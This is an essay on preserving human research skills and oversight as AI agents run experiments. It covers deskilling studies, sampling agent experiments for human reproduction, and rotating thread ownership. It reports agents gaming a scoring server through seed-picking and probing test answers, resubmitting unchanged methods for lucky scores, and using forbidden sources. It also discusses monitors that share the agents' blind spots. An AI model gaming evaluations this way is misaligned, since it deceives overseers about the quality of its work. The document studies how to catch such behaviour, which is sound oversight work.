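The researcher has to make her attempt before she sees the agent's answer. Once she has read that the training data might contain benchmark questions, checking for them seems obvious, and she can easily believe she would have thought of it herself. But as a reviewer, she needs to think of that check when the agent hasn't.

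The ban on AI also needs enforcing. When Shen and Tamkin (2026) first piloted their experiment on programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. A research team could more simply provide a computer with no AI tools on it.

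### Why researchers should not choose their own tasks

People who choose their own practice tasks will tend to pick ones they can do. Suppose a queue contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and a researcher can solve 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. She would solve about 55% of a random sample, but about 75% of a set she chose herself if nine in ten of her picks were easy.

Self-selection also hides decline. If her success rate on hard tasks falls from 30% to 10%, her overall rate drops from 55% to 45% on the random sample, but only from 75% to 73% on the tasks she chooses. These figures are invented, but the distortion will be similar whenever people avoid tasks they find difficult.

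Random samples are still small, since a researcher who does one task every two weeks makes only 26 attempts a year. If her true success rate is 55%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect most changes. Eight researchers together make 208 attempts, which narrows the margin to about 7 points. The scores can therefore show whether a team is losing a skill, but for an individual, the notes on what she missed are more informative than her score.

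### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence that experts lose a skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after.

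The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterward. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program at the start of 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing inspection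 times important and suspects that the two groups of patients still differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. The centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% found without AI at the same centers a few months earlier, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. Since AI usually raises detection in randomized trials, something other than lost skill may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks good in trials partly because doctors exposed to it get worse without it, but their data fit either explanation.

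*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), did not find deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

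| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before, but the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden any harm from AI.

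Pedersen and colleagues also point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on AI may lower people's unaided performance only while they keep using it. If so, the Polish study is the closer parallel for researchers, who work with agents every day and have no plans to stop.

A longer study is more reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. This study was not randomized either, and three years of experience could again have offset any loss of skill from using AI.

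### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots have supervised automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and removed different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

The pilots could still handle the aircraft with the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) both off. They made few serious errors, though only two of them said they at least sometimes practiced flying this way.

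They had much more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant navigation error. Seven misjudged or missed the point where a pilot must abandon a landing. All had learned to navigate this way in training, but none still practiced it.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong. Twelve still followed the faulty reading away from their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was working. A researcher can make the same mistake by approving a result she finds odd. Pilots who had practiced dealing with puzzling instruments did no better, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar failures.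 That is a good reason to draw practice tasks from the live queue, where the problems are less predictable.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and it did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost because of automation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that actively following the automation may help preserve the skill, though they question how well people can pay attention to a system that rarely fails.

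Even well-learned physical skills may fade somewhat. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, performed worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flight experience did, so a senior researcher's years of experience may not keep her from losing skills she has stopped practicing.

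A researcher also should not rely on her own impression of her unaided skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five maneuvers was below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate.

### Do manual-flying rules work?

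According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but they lose the right to fly by instruments, which is more mentally demanding, after six months. This difference fits a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and then stopped them from flying for four months. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

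These limits concern pilots who stop flying, whereas airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Many airlines let them turn it off at times to practice, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow.

Encouraging researchers to practice unaided may not be enough. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying manually because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. Most respondents also thought simulator training alone was insufficient. Researchers would have a similar reason to avoid unaided practice if managers used their practice scores in performance reviews.

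The evidence that manual-flying policies work is indirect. *Flying the Needles* links recent practice to better flying, but it compares long-haul with short-haul pilots, who may differ in other ways. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and aircraft control, though 16 pilots are too few to rule one out. A convincing test would assign some pilots to extra manual flying and compare them with others months later, and none of these studies did that.

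### Learning a skill for the first time

A junior researcher may never have designed an experiment without an agent, and so may have no skill to maintain. The evidence from experienced pilots does not cover her. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding about aircraft control depends on pilots having mastered that skill first, and might not hold if airlines reduced that part of their training.

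To test learning directly, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 regular Python programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. Half were allowed to use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a moderate to large difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The paper describes this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The gap appeared at every level of programming experience, so senior researchers may also learn less when they use AI to learn something new. AI did not make people significantly faster on average.

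How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
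| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may simply have asked better questions, and the groups are very small. The comparison still suggests a rule under which juniors ask an agent about concepts but fix their own errors. Participants who worked this way took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

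The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterward, so it cannot show the effects of working with agents for a year. Agents may do more damage than the chat assistant did, as Shen and Tamkin expect, because they require less thought from the user. Consistent with that prediction, Balepur and colleagues found that students understood less of their programs when an agent had edited the code.

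*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants were tested without AI, then allowed to request its help, then tested again without it. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of the difference may be due to people who needed help being more likely to request it.

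AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and reported better quality measures after training with AI. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible because the software marks possible polyps while the trainee still performs the examination, whereas a research agent can leave the trainee with nothing to do.

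A laboratory may not notice that its juniors have stopped learning, because their AI-assisted work can look as good as anyone else's. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether newcomers are developing them. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is reducing learning on a large scale.

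Unaided tests can distinguish people who use AI to support their practice from those who use it as a replacement. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that enforces no limit on AI, and checked which of them reached two major supervised contests that ban it. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting the first group and excluding the second. The study was observational, but it supports testing juniors without AI instead of judging them by their output.

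Random tasks from the live queue are useful for testing a junior researcher, but many will be far too hard for her to learn from. A supervisor could start her on small, complete experiments whose results are already known, and discuss each attempt with her before showing her the agent's version. Once she can finish most of these, she can start taking randomly drawn tasks.

Zheng (2026), in *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI*, proposes that trainees rotate through roles such as problem framer, statistical analyst and AI auditor, on projects with imperfect data and conflicting interpretations. A one-semester pilot of Zheng's wider mentoring program at Columbia University involved 20 faculty fellows and 15 student interns. The interns' self-rated progress and their contact with faculty dipped in the same week, which could mean that regular mentoring helps. The pilot relied on descriptive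 data and self-reports, so it does not show whether the interns became able to do more without AI.

### Practicing judgment as well as execution

Writing code by hand will not necessarily keep a researcher good at choosing problems or doubting results. The 747 pilots could still control the aircraft, but this did not help them keep track of the route. Casner and colleagues also think that steering by hand while following the flight director probably does too little to keep pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp, because the display already shows them what to do. A researcher who implements an agent's experimental plan by hand is in much the same position, because the agent has already made the decisions.

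Debugging is probably the most useful kind of execution to practice, because it requires forming a theory of what went wrong and testing it, much as a researcher does when she distrusts a result. This is an inference from the nature of the tasks, since no study here measured whether practicing debugging makes people better at rejecting bad findings.

Choosing the next experiment is harder to practice because nobody knows the right answer when the task comes up. Comparing the researcher's choice with the agent's shows only whether they agree. The colleague can score the reasons for each choice, and the team can run both experiments in a few cases where they need few resources. The team can also adapt Anthropic's next-step test by having the researcher choose the next step in an old project and then see what happened. This gives quick feedback, but the record shows only the results of the step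 the team actually took.

The choice of a whole research problem may take years to prove right or wrong, so a four-hour exercise can hardly reproduce it. Researchers probably need to keep making some of these choices for real, with enough time and computing to pursue the problems they choose.

### Skills that can be let go

The strongest argument against unaided practice is that unaided performance often doesn't matter. If AI is always available, a patient should care how many polyps the doctor finds with its help, and a laboratory should care what researchers and agents produce together. People have given up many skills to reliable machines without harm, and practicing to preserve such skills takes time away from research.

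Researchers probably don't need unaided practice in skills whose absence causes visible failures. A researcher who forgets how to format a string in Python loses little, because an agent can supply the code and the program will usually fail if it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin similarly left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a search or an AI query easily fixes a syntax error. Plotting and scheduling jobs on a cluster are probably also safe to stop practicing.

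The argument is weaker for skills that people use to check the AI. Filter B, for example, caused no visible failure, so someone had to think to check for leaked questions. If agents reliably did this, nobody would need her to review the decision. For each skill, a team can ask whether a mistake would come to light if nobody on the team had that skill. If so, the team can drop the skill from the practice queue.

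As agents improve, their attempts at, say, experimental design may become so much better than a researcher's that comparing the two teaches her nothing, and she may not be able to tell which is better. Her approval of a design would then no longer be a check on its quality, and more practice may not change that. The team would at least be able to see from the practice scores that this had happened.

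### How often to practice, and what it costs

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who stopped using a skill. The loss of skill was close to zero immediately after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, enough to put the average person at about the 8th percentile of people who had just been trained. Skill declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

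A thread owner should lose skill more slowly than this, because she still reads about experiments every day even if she no longer designs them. A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), collects 1,344 results from 457 reports and criticizes earlier reviews for relying on few studies, most of which covered short periods. But it covers skills with a physical component, so it is not a close match for research either.

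Nobody has established how often researchers need to practice. The most relevant evidence is probably from Mengelkoch and colleagues, who found significant losses in pilots' cognitive skills after four months without practice. With one session every two weeks and a shuffled order of four categories, a researcher never goes more than 14 weeks without practicing a given category, which is slightly under four months. With monthly sessions, the longest gap would be seven months.

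As a hypothetical example, suppose each researcher does one session a fortnight, which takes four hours for the attempt, one for the comparison and one of a colleague's time for scoring. That averages 7.5% of each researcher's time in an 80-hour fortnight. A team of eight would spend 48 hours a fortnight, equivalent to 0.6 of a full-time position.

The lost output could be larger, because researchers also direct agents. At OpenAI's August 2026 ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, the eight researchers would oversee about 248 agent-workdays a fortnight. If agents' work fell in proportion to the directing time lost, the team would lose about 19 agent-workdays. The real loss should be smaller, since agents can keep running during a researcher's four-hour session unless they reach a decision gate and have to wait for her.

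Monthly sessions would take half as much time. A team could also drop the categories it has decided to no longer maintain and practice the others more often, or replace some live tasks with shorter exercises from old projects. Casner and colleagues similarly suggest that pilots could maintain some cognitive skills on computer-based simulators instead of in the aircraft.

Practice time also needs protection from deadlines. A team under pressure will be tempted to cancel practice first, because missing a session causes no visible harm.

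## Independent human reproduction of a sample of experiments

Reproducing an agent's experiment takes the same skills as unaided practice, but it tests the result rather than the researcher, without relying on the agent's own account.

Most of the evidence on how well people reproduce published papers comes from social scientists, who have been doing it for years. The evidence from automated AI research comes mainly from the project Anthropic published in April 2026 and from its successor.

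### Rerunning, rewriting and repeating

A team can rerun the agent's code on the same data, rewrite the code from a description of the experiment, or repeat the study with new data or a new model. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes robustness checks, which use the same data but make different reasonable choices in the analysis.

These methods find different errors. The table lists some that could have occurred in the test of filter B, which seemed to raise a benchmark score from 61.0 to 63.5.

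| Possible error | Rerun | Rewrite | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reported a score that its code never produced | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| The gain came from a lucky random seed | Only with new seeds | Usually | Usually |
| The code applied the wrong filter | No | Yes | Only with new code |
| Benchmark questions leaked into the training pages | No | No | Yes, with a new benchmark |
| The filter helps only small models | No | No | Yes, with a larger model |

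Rerunning an experiment is the reproduction method that takes the least work, and it is much more useful with new seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested ways for a model to improve by training on its own answers. With the first seed, a model trained using a method based on majority voting solved 20 new problems out of 175 but could no longer solve 11 it had solved before. With two other seeds, it gained 19 and lost 29, then gained 18 and lost 24. A team that ran only the first seed would have adopted a method that lost more problems than it gained with the other two.

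Rewriting the code can reveal that the original runs but implements the wrong algorithm, one of the faults that Kong and colleagues collected. It can also expose details that nobody thought to question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which could tip off the model being tested. Rerunning the code would keep the file name and confirm the result, but someone rewriting it would probably choose another name and might get a different result.

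Neither method would have exposed the problem with filter B. The leaked questions are in both the training data and the benchmark, so even a flawless rewrite would return about 63.5. The team needed a benchmark whose questions were not in the training pages.

### Anthropic's 97% result

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the original technical report on Anthropic's project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives enough detail to work out what each kind of reproduction would have shown. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two chat replies, using only the judgments of a half-billion-parameter model. The two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered only 23% of the performance gap.

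The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, and some abused this. They tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. They also worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

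The team then tried two of the agents' methods on other kinds of data. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance on code worse. These tests were fairly generous because they allowed some retuning.

Finally, the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat data. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method" in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting. If the technical report is right, this was not the 97% method, and nobody has published a test of that method at production scale.

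Rerunning the code would not have predicted the method's failure on Sonnet 4, because with the same small models and data it would presumably have done well again. Trying new seeds would have been worthwhile, given what the agents did with seeds, but a gain that held up with new seeds could still have depended on the small models.

A rewrite would probably have succeeded too, for the same reason, but it could have shown the person doing it what to check next. The method corrects the weak model's labels using the strong model's own preferences between replies. Wen and colleagues found that on the production data these preferences were too weak to correct much. Someone who had built the method herself would know that it depended on these preferences, and could have measured them on a few hundred production examples before training anything.

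In a repeat of the study with new data, the best method did only half as well on code as on mathematics. That was a warning, but the failure appeared only in a repeat with a production model and production data. That test changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely, in which case the method might still work. A team could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, for example by first trying the original chat data on a larger model.

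The follow-up project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), made such repeats routine. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. For all ten, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked with, but these had at most 14 billion parameters, so this is still weak evidence about production models. In a separate early test, agents worked directly on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released model closed 72%. A laboratory that can afford to do the research on the target model avoids the question of whether the results transfer.

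Nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, an important omission that *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same paper, acknowledges.

### How many experiments to reproduce

The agents in the follow-up project proposed 1,601 methods across their runs. Chen and colleagues point out that this is far more than a person could rerun, so people can only reproduce a sample.

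Suppose a share *p* of a team's experiments is seriously wrong, and a reproduction of a wrong experiment detects the error with probability *d*. If the team picks an experiment at random, the chance that it is wrong and that the reproduction shows this is *pd*. The chance that *n* reproductions all come back clean is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

If 5% of experiments are wrong and people reproduce 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 64% if reproducing a wrong experiment always reveals the error, and about 40% if it does so half the time.

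The same formula gives the number of clean reproductions a team needs to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of experiments are wrong. If 5% were wrong, a sample of that size should come up clean at most 5% of the time. With perfect detection, this means 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 reproductions.

| Detection probability *d* | Chance that 20 reproductions find an error | Clean reproductions needed |
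|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 119 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 299 |

These figures assume a very large number of experiments. With perfect detection, a team that had run only 200 would still need 51 clean reproductions instead of 59.

The value of *d* depends on the error as well as the person. A rerun has a *d* of zero for the leak in filter B, so any number of clean reruns would give no evidence about it. A team can estimate its own *d* for particular kinds of error by deliberately planting errors of those kinds.

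### Random and targeted samples

Random sampling is inefficient when the team already has some idea where the errors are. Surprisingly good results are one place to look, because luck, leaks and cheating all tend to raise scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. The agents' reported score was the best of roughly 150, so it is probably too high even if nobody did anything wrong.

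In an invented example, a team has 200 experiments, 20 of which had surprising results. Five of the surprising results are wrong, as are five of the other 180, so the overall error rate is 5%. Reproducing a wrong experiment reveals the error half the time, and the team can do 20 reproductions.

| Sample of 20 | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random from all 200 | About 40% |
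| All 20 surprising experiments | 97% |
| 10 surprising, 10 of the rest | About 81% |

The targeted sample is much better at finding an error, but it cannot show how common errors are among the other 180 experiments. Choosing it also depends on the team knowing which results should be surprising, and Filter B's 2.5-point gain might have looked ordinary.

The team can estimate the overall error rate from the mixed sample if it weights each group by its size. If the team detected errors in two of the ten surprising experiments and none of the ten others, the weighted rate of detected errors would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0%, or 2%. The 0% is unreliable, however, because even with perfect detection, finding no errors in ten experiments is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% in that group.

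Sampling by stakes instead prioritizes experiments by the expected loss a reproduction would prevent. This is about *pdL*, where *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reproduction catches the error, and *L* is the loss the error would cause. For example, an experiment with a 2% chance of being wrong that will shape a $10 million training run should be reproduced before one with a 20% chance that will shape a $10,000 run. If *d* is the same for both and an error would waste the whole run, the expected losses without a reproduction are $200,000 and $2,000. These figures are also invented.

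Even if the team samples mostly by stakes or surprise, it should pick some experiments at random. Only the random picks can reveal errors where nobody expects them. They also make it harder for an agent, or a thread owner under pressure, to guess which results will go unchecked. The software should draw the random picks only after the results are final.

### How well people reproduce research

The largest controlled comparison comes from social science. In the 2024 AI Replication Games, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published paper, its data and its code (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. The "AI-led" teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to work through ChatGPT.

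| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed a good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The AI-led column is now mainly of historical interest because the models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The first two columns are more relevant to a researcher who reproduces an agent's work with AI help. People with ChatGPT reproduced results about as often as people without it but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in major errors is only just significant before adjustment (p = 0.049) but stronger after it (p = 0.006). In later focus groups, the AI-assisted participants said that AI had sped up their work, but they were no faster than people without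 it.

The games also show that a successful rerun proves little. Nearly all the human-only teams obtained the published numbers, yet they missed most of the known errors in the code. Across all 103 teams, the average share missed was 85%. Allowing for the estimated differences between the groups, human-only teams missed roughly 78%, which would put *d* near 0.2, the bottom row of the sampling table. This estimate is pessimistic for research on AI, because the known errors included minor ones and the teams were reading unfamiliar code under time pressure. But it is a good reason not to assume that *d* is close to 1.

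Rewriting an experiment's code takes much longer than rerunning it. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked people with machine learning PhDs to reproduce three conference papers without the original code. After 48 hours of work, the best of three attempts met 41.4% of the grading criteria on average, weighted by importance. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same papers. The comparison with AI is out of date, but people have presumably not become much faster at this without AI.

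Even when an analysis is sound, a careful rewrite of it often gives different results. Kohler and colleagues had AI agents rewrite the analyses of 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed to be reproducible. For the three best agents, more than 70% of the estimates fell within the original 95% confidence intervals, and more than 85% had the right sign. Most mismatches arose because the paper had not fully described its method.

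Most mismatches between a person's result and the agent's can be false alarms. Suppose a person's rewrite gives a different result for 90% of wrong experiments and 25% of sound ones, and 5% of experiments are wrong. Then only 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.2375), or about 16%, of the mismatches would come from wrong experiments. The person who did the rewrite has to spend more time comparing her code with the agent's to find out why the results differ.

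Better descriptions would reduce the false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' project, each agent had to write a short paper on its method before training began, and the system froze the text before any result came in. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out something a reader would need to reproduce it. These steps take no human time and could make human rewrites much quicker.

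### AI as the reproducer

People are slow and miss a lot, so AI could do the reproducing instead, and for reruns it is clearly the better choice. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can rerun published research from its code and data. According to Anthropic, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time to saturating it in fifteen months. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists it as solved by Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. The benchmark's developers first had to correct some of the grading by hand because the answer key was partly wrong, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes three days of checking before the announcement.

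Published papers outside the benchmark can still be difficult to reproduce. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, an agent reproduced 20 of 33 biomedical papers, and did much better where the data and code were accessible. A research laboratory has its own data and code, so access should be less of an obstacle there. Liu and colleagues' registry also ties each reported number to an executed run, which already covers part of what a rerun would check.

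Chen and colleagues estimated that an automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Each of their methods trained in about half an hour on one GPU, so retraining all 1,601 with a new seed would take about 800 GPU-hours. Retraining would target the most common form of cheating they found, in which the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. This accounted for 26 of the 39 methods (2.4% of the total) that their monitor flagged.

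The main objection to using AI to reproduce experiments is that it may share the original agent's blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with the same weights, data and training will make correlated errors. They add that training on human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which is also a problem for people who only read the work. The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues found that their agents converged on similar methods, with 98% of the proposals for reducing flattery using one basic approach. This makes similar mistakes more likely but doesn't prove that they occur. The monitor that looked for cheating also used the same model as the agents, so the 2.4% could be too low.

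An invented example shows why shared blind spots matter. Suppose a model cannot detect 40% of the errors it makes, and each AI reproduction catches half of the others. One reproduction then catches 30% of all errors, five catch 58%, and adding more can never raise the total above 60%. If a person catches half of all errors, whether or not the model can detect them, adding one human reproduction to the five raises the total to 79%.

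A model from another developer might provide some of the same benefit more cheaply. It has different weights, although much of its training data is probably similar. Human reviewers share biases too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, and this calculation assumes quite a good reviewer. If her *d* were 0.2, she would raise the total only to about 67%.

### Staying independent while using AI

Few researchers would now rewrite an experiment without any AI help, and banning it would make most reproductions too expensive. But if she asks the same agent to write the new version, she may only repeat its mistakes under her own name. Some precautions can preserve most of the independence:

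- She has not worked on the research thread or approved any of its decisions.
- Neither she nor her AI tool can see the original code or results until her version is finished. In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues found that agents who could see the results often copied them.
- Her tool runs on a different model, preferably from another developer, and has no access to the original agent's memory or notes.
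- She makes the choices that the description leaves open, such as how to handle missing data, and writes them down before asking the tool for suggestions.
- The team decides in advance how close a match must be.

The software should enforce the ban on seeing the original, because instructions aren't always enough. Starace and colleagues barred agents from using the original authors' code, but found that agents had used forbidden sources in 10 of 646 runs.

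The last precaution prevents her from adjusting her code until it gives the expected number. In the filter example, suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and both the agent and the reproducer average three runs. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/3), or 0.33, so about 95% of honest reproductions should fall within 0.65 points of the agent's score. A larger gap is worth investigating. The 0.4 is invented, but a team can measure its own figure by running the same code with several seeds.

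Independence is harder to achieve when interpreting results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that several correct findings can share an assumption, so treating them as independent evidence produces false confidence. For example, a model might appear honest in ten evaluations because it recognizes all ten as tests. A reproducer could confirm all ten results, but someone would still have to judge whether the evaluations measure honesty.

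### What a team can afford

Human-only teams in the AI Replication Games averaged 2.8 people and took about 82 minutes per rerun, or nearly four hours of human work. Brodeur and colleagues cite average costs of $365 to $750 for each study that economics journals check, so 59 reruns would cost about $22,000 to $44,000 at those rates. Fifty-nine rewrites at PaperBench's 48 hours each would take 2,832 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time. Most of an agent's experiments are much smaller than a conference paper. Wen and colleagues also spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, but they expect this to change as agents produce ideas that are harder to follow.

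One scheme that takes little staff time is to have agents rerun every experiment with new seeds while people rewrite a few. Suppose a team of eight runs 200 experiments a month. Each month, people rewrite two experiments that the software picks at random and two that the team picks because the stakes are high. If each rewrite takes one person two days, that is 8 of the team's 160 working days, or 5%. Before using a method in a large training run, the team also repeats the study on new data and a larger model, which mostly takes computing time.

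After a year, the team would have rewritten 24 randomly chosen experiments. If no serious errors turned up in any of them and *d* were 0.5, the team could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 23% of its experiments were seriously wrong. Certifying agents' work this way would take more rewriting than any team would be willing to do.

The errors people find may be more useful than the statistics. If someone rewriting an experiment finds that an agent averaged over the wrong runs, agents can search that year's other 2,400 experiments for the same mistake. That person has also rebuilt one of the team's experiments from scratch, which few of her colleagues may have done recently.

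## Rotating human ownership of research threads

Rotating ownership puts a newcomer in charge of a whole research thread, where she can question its goal and early choices as well as its numbers. Someone who reproduces an experiment, by contrast, takes a fresh look at one result and then goes back to her own work. With rotation, several people come to know the thread over time, but at each handover the team takes it away from the person who knows it best.

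No AI laboratory seems to have published a trial of rotation on threads run by agents. The evidence comes from hospitals, auditing and software projects.

### Changing who watches and changing who owns

In an attention shift, someone else watches the agents for a few hours or days, but the thread owner stays the same. For example, a colleague can take over after the owner has answered eighteen requests in an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and dividing the oversight of long or high-stakes runs among several people. Such schedules don't rely on a tired reviewer to notice that her judgment is failing. These recommendations seem sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them.

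The colleague on shift is rested but knows little about the thread. She can stop a crashed run or reject a plainly wrong result, but she should not approve filter B for the large training run. The pipeline should hold decisions like that for the owner.

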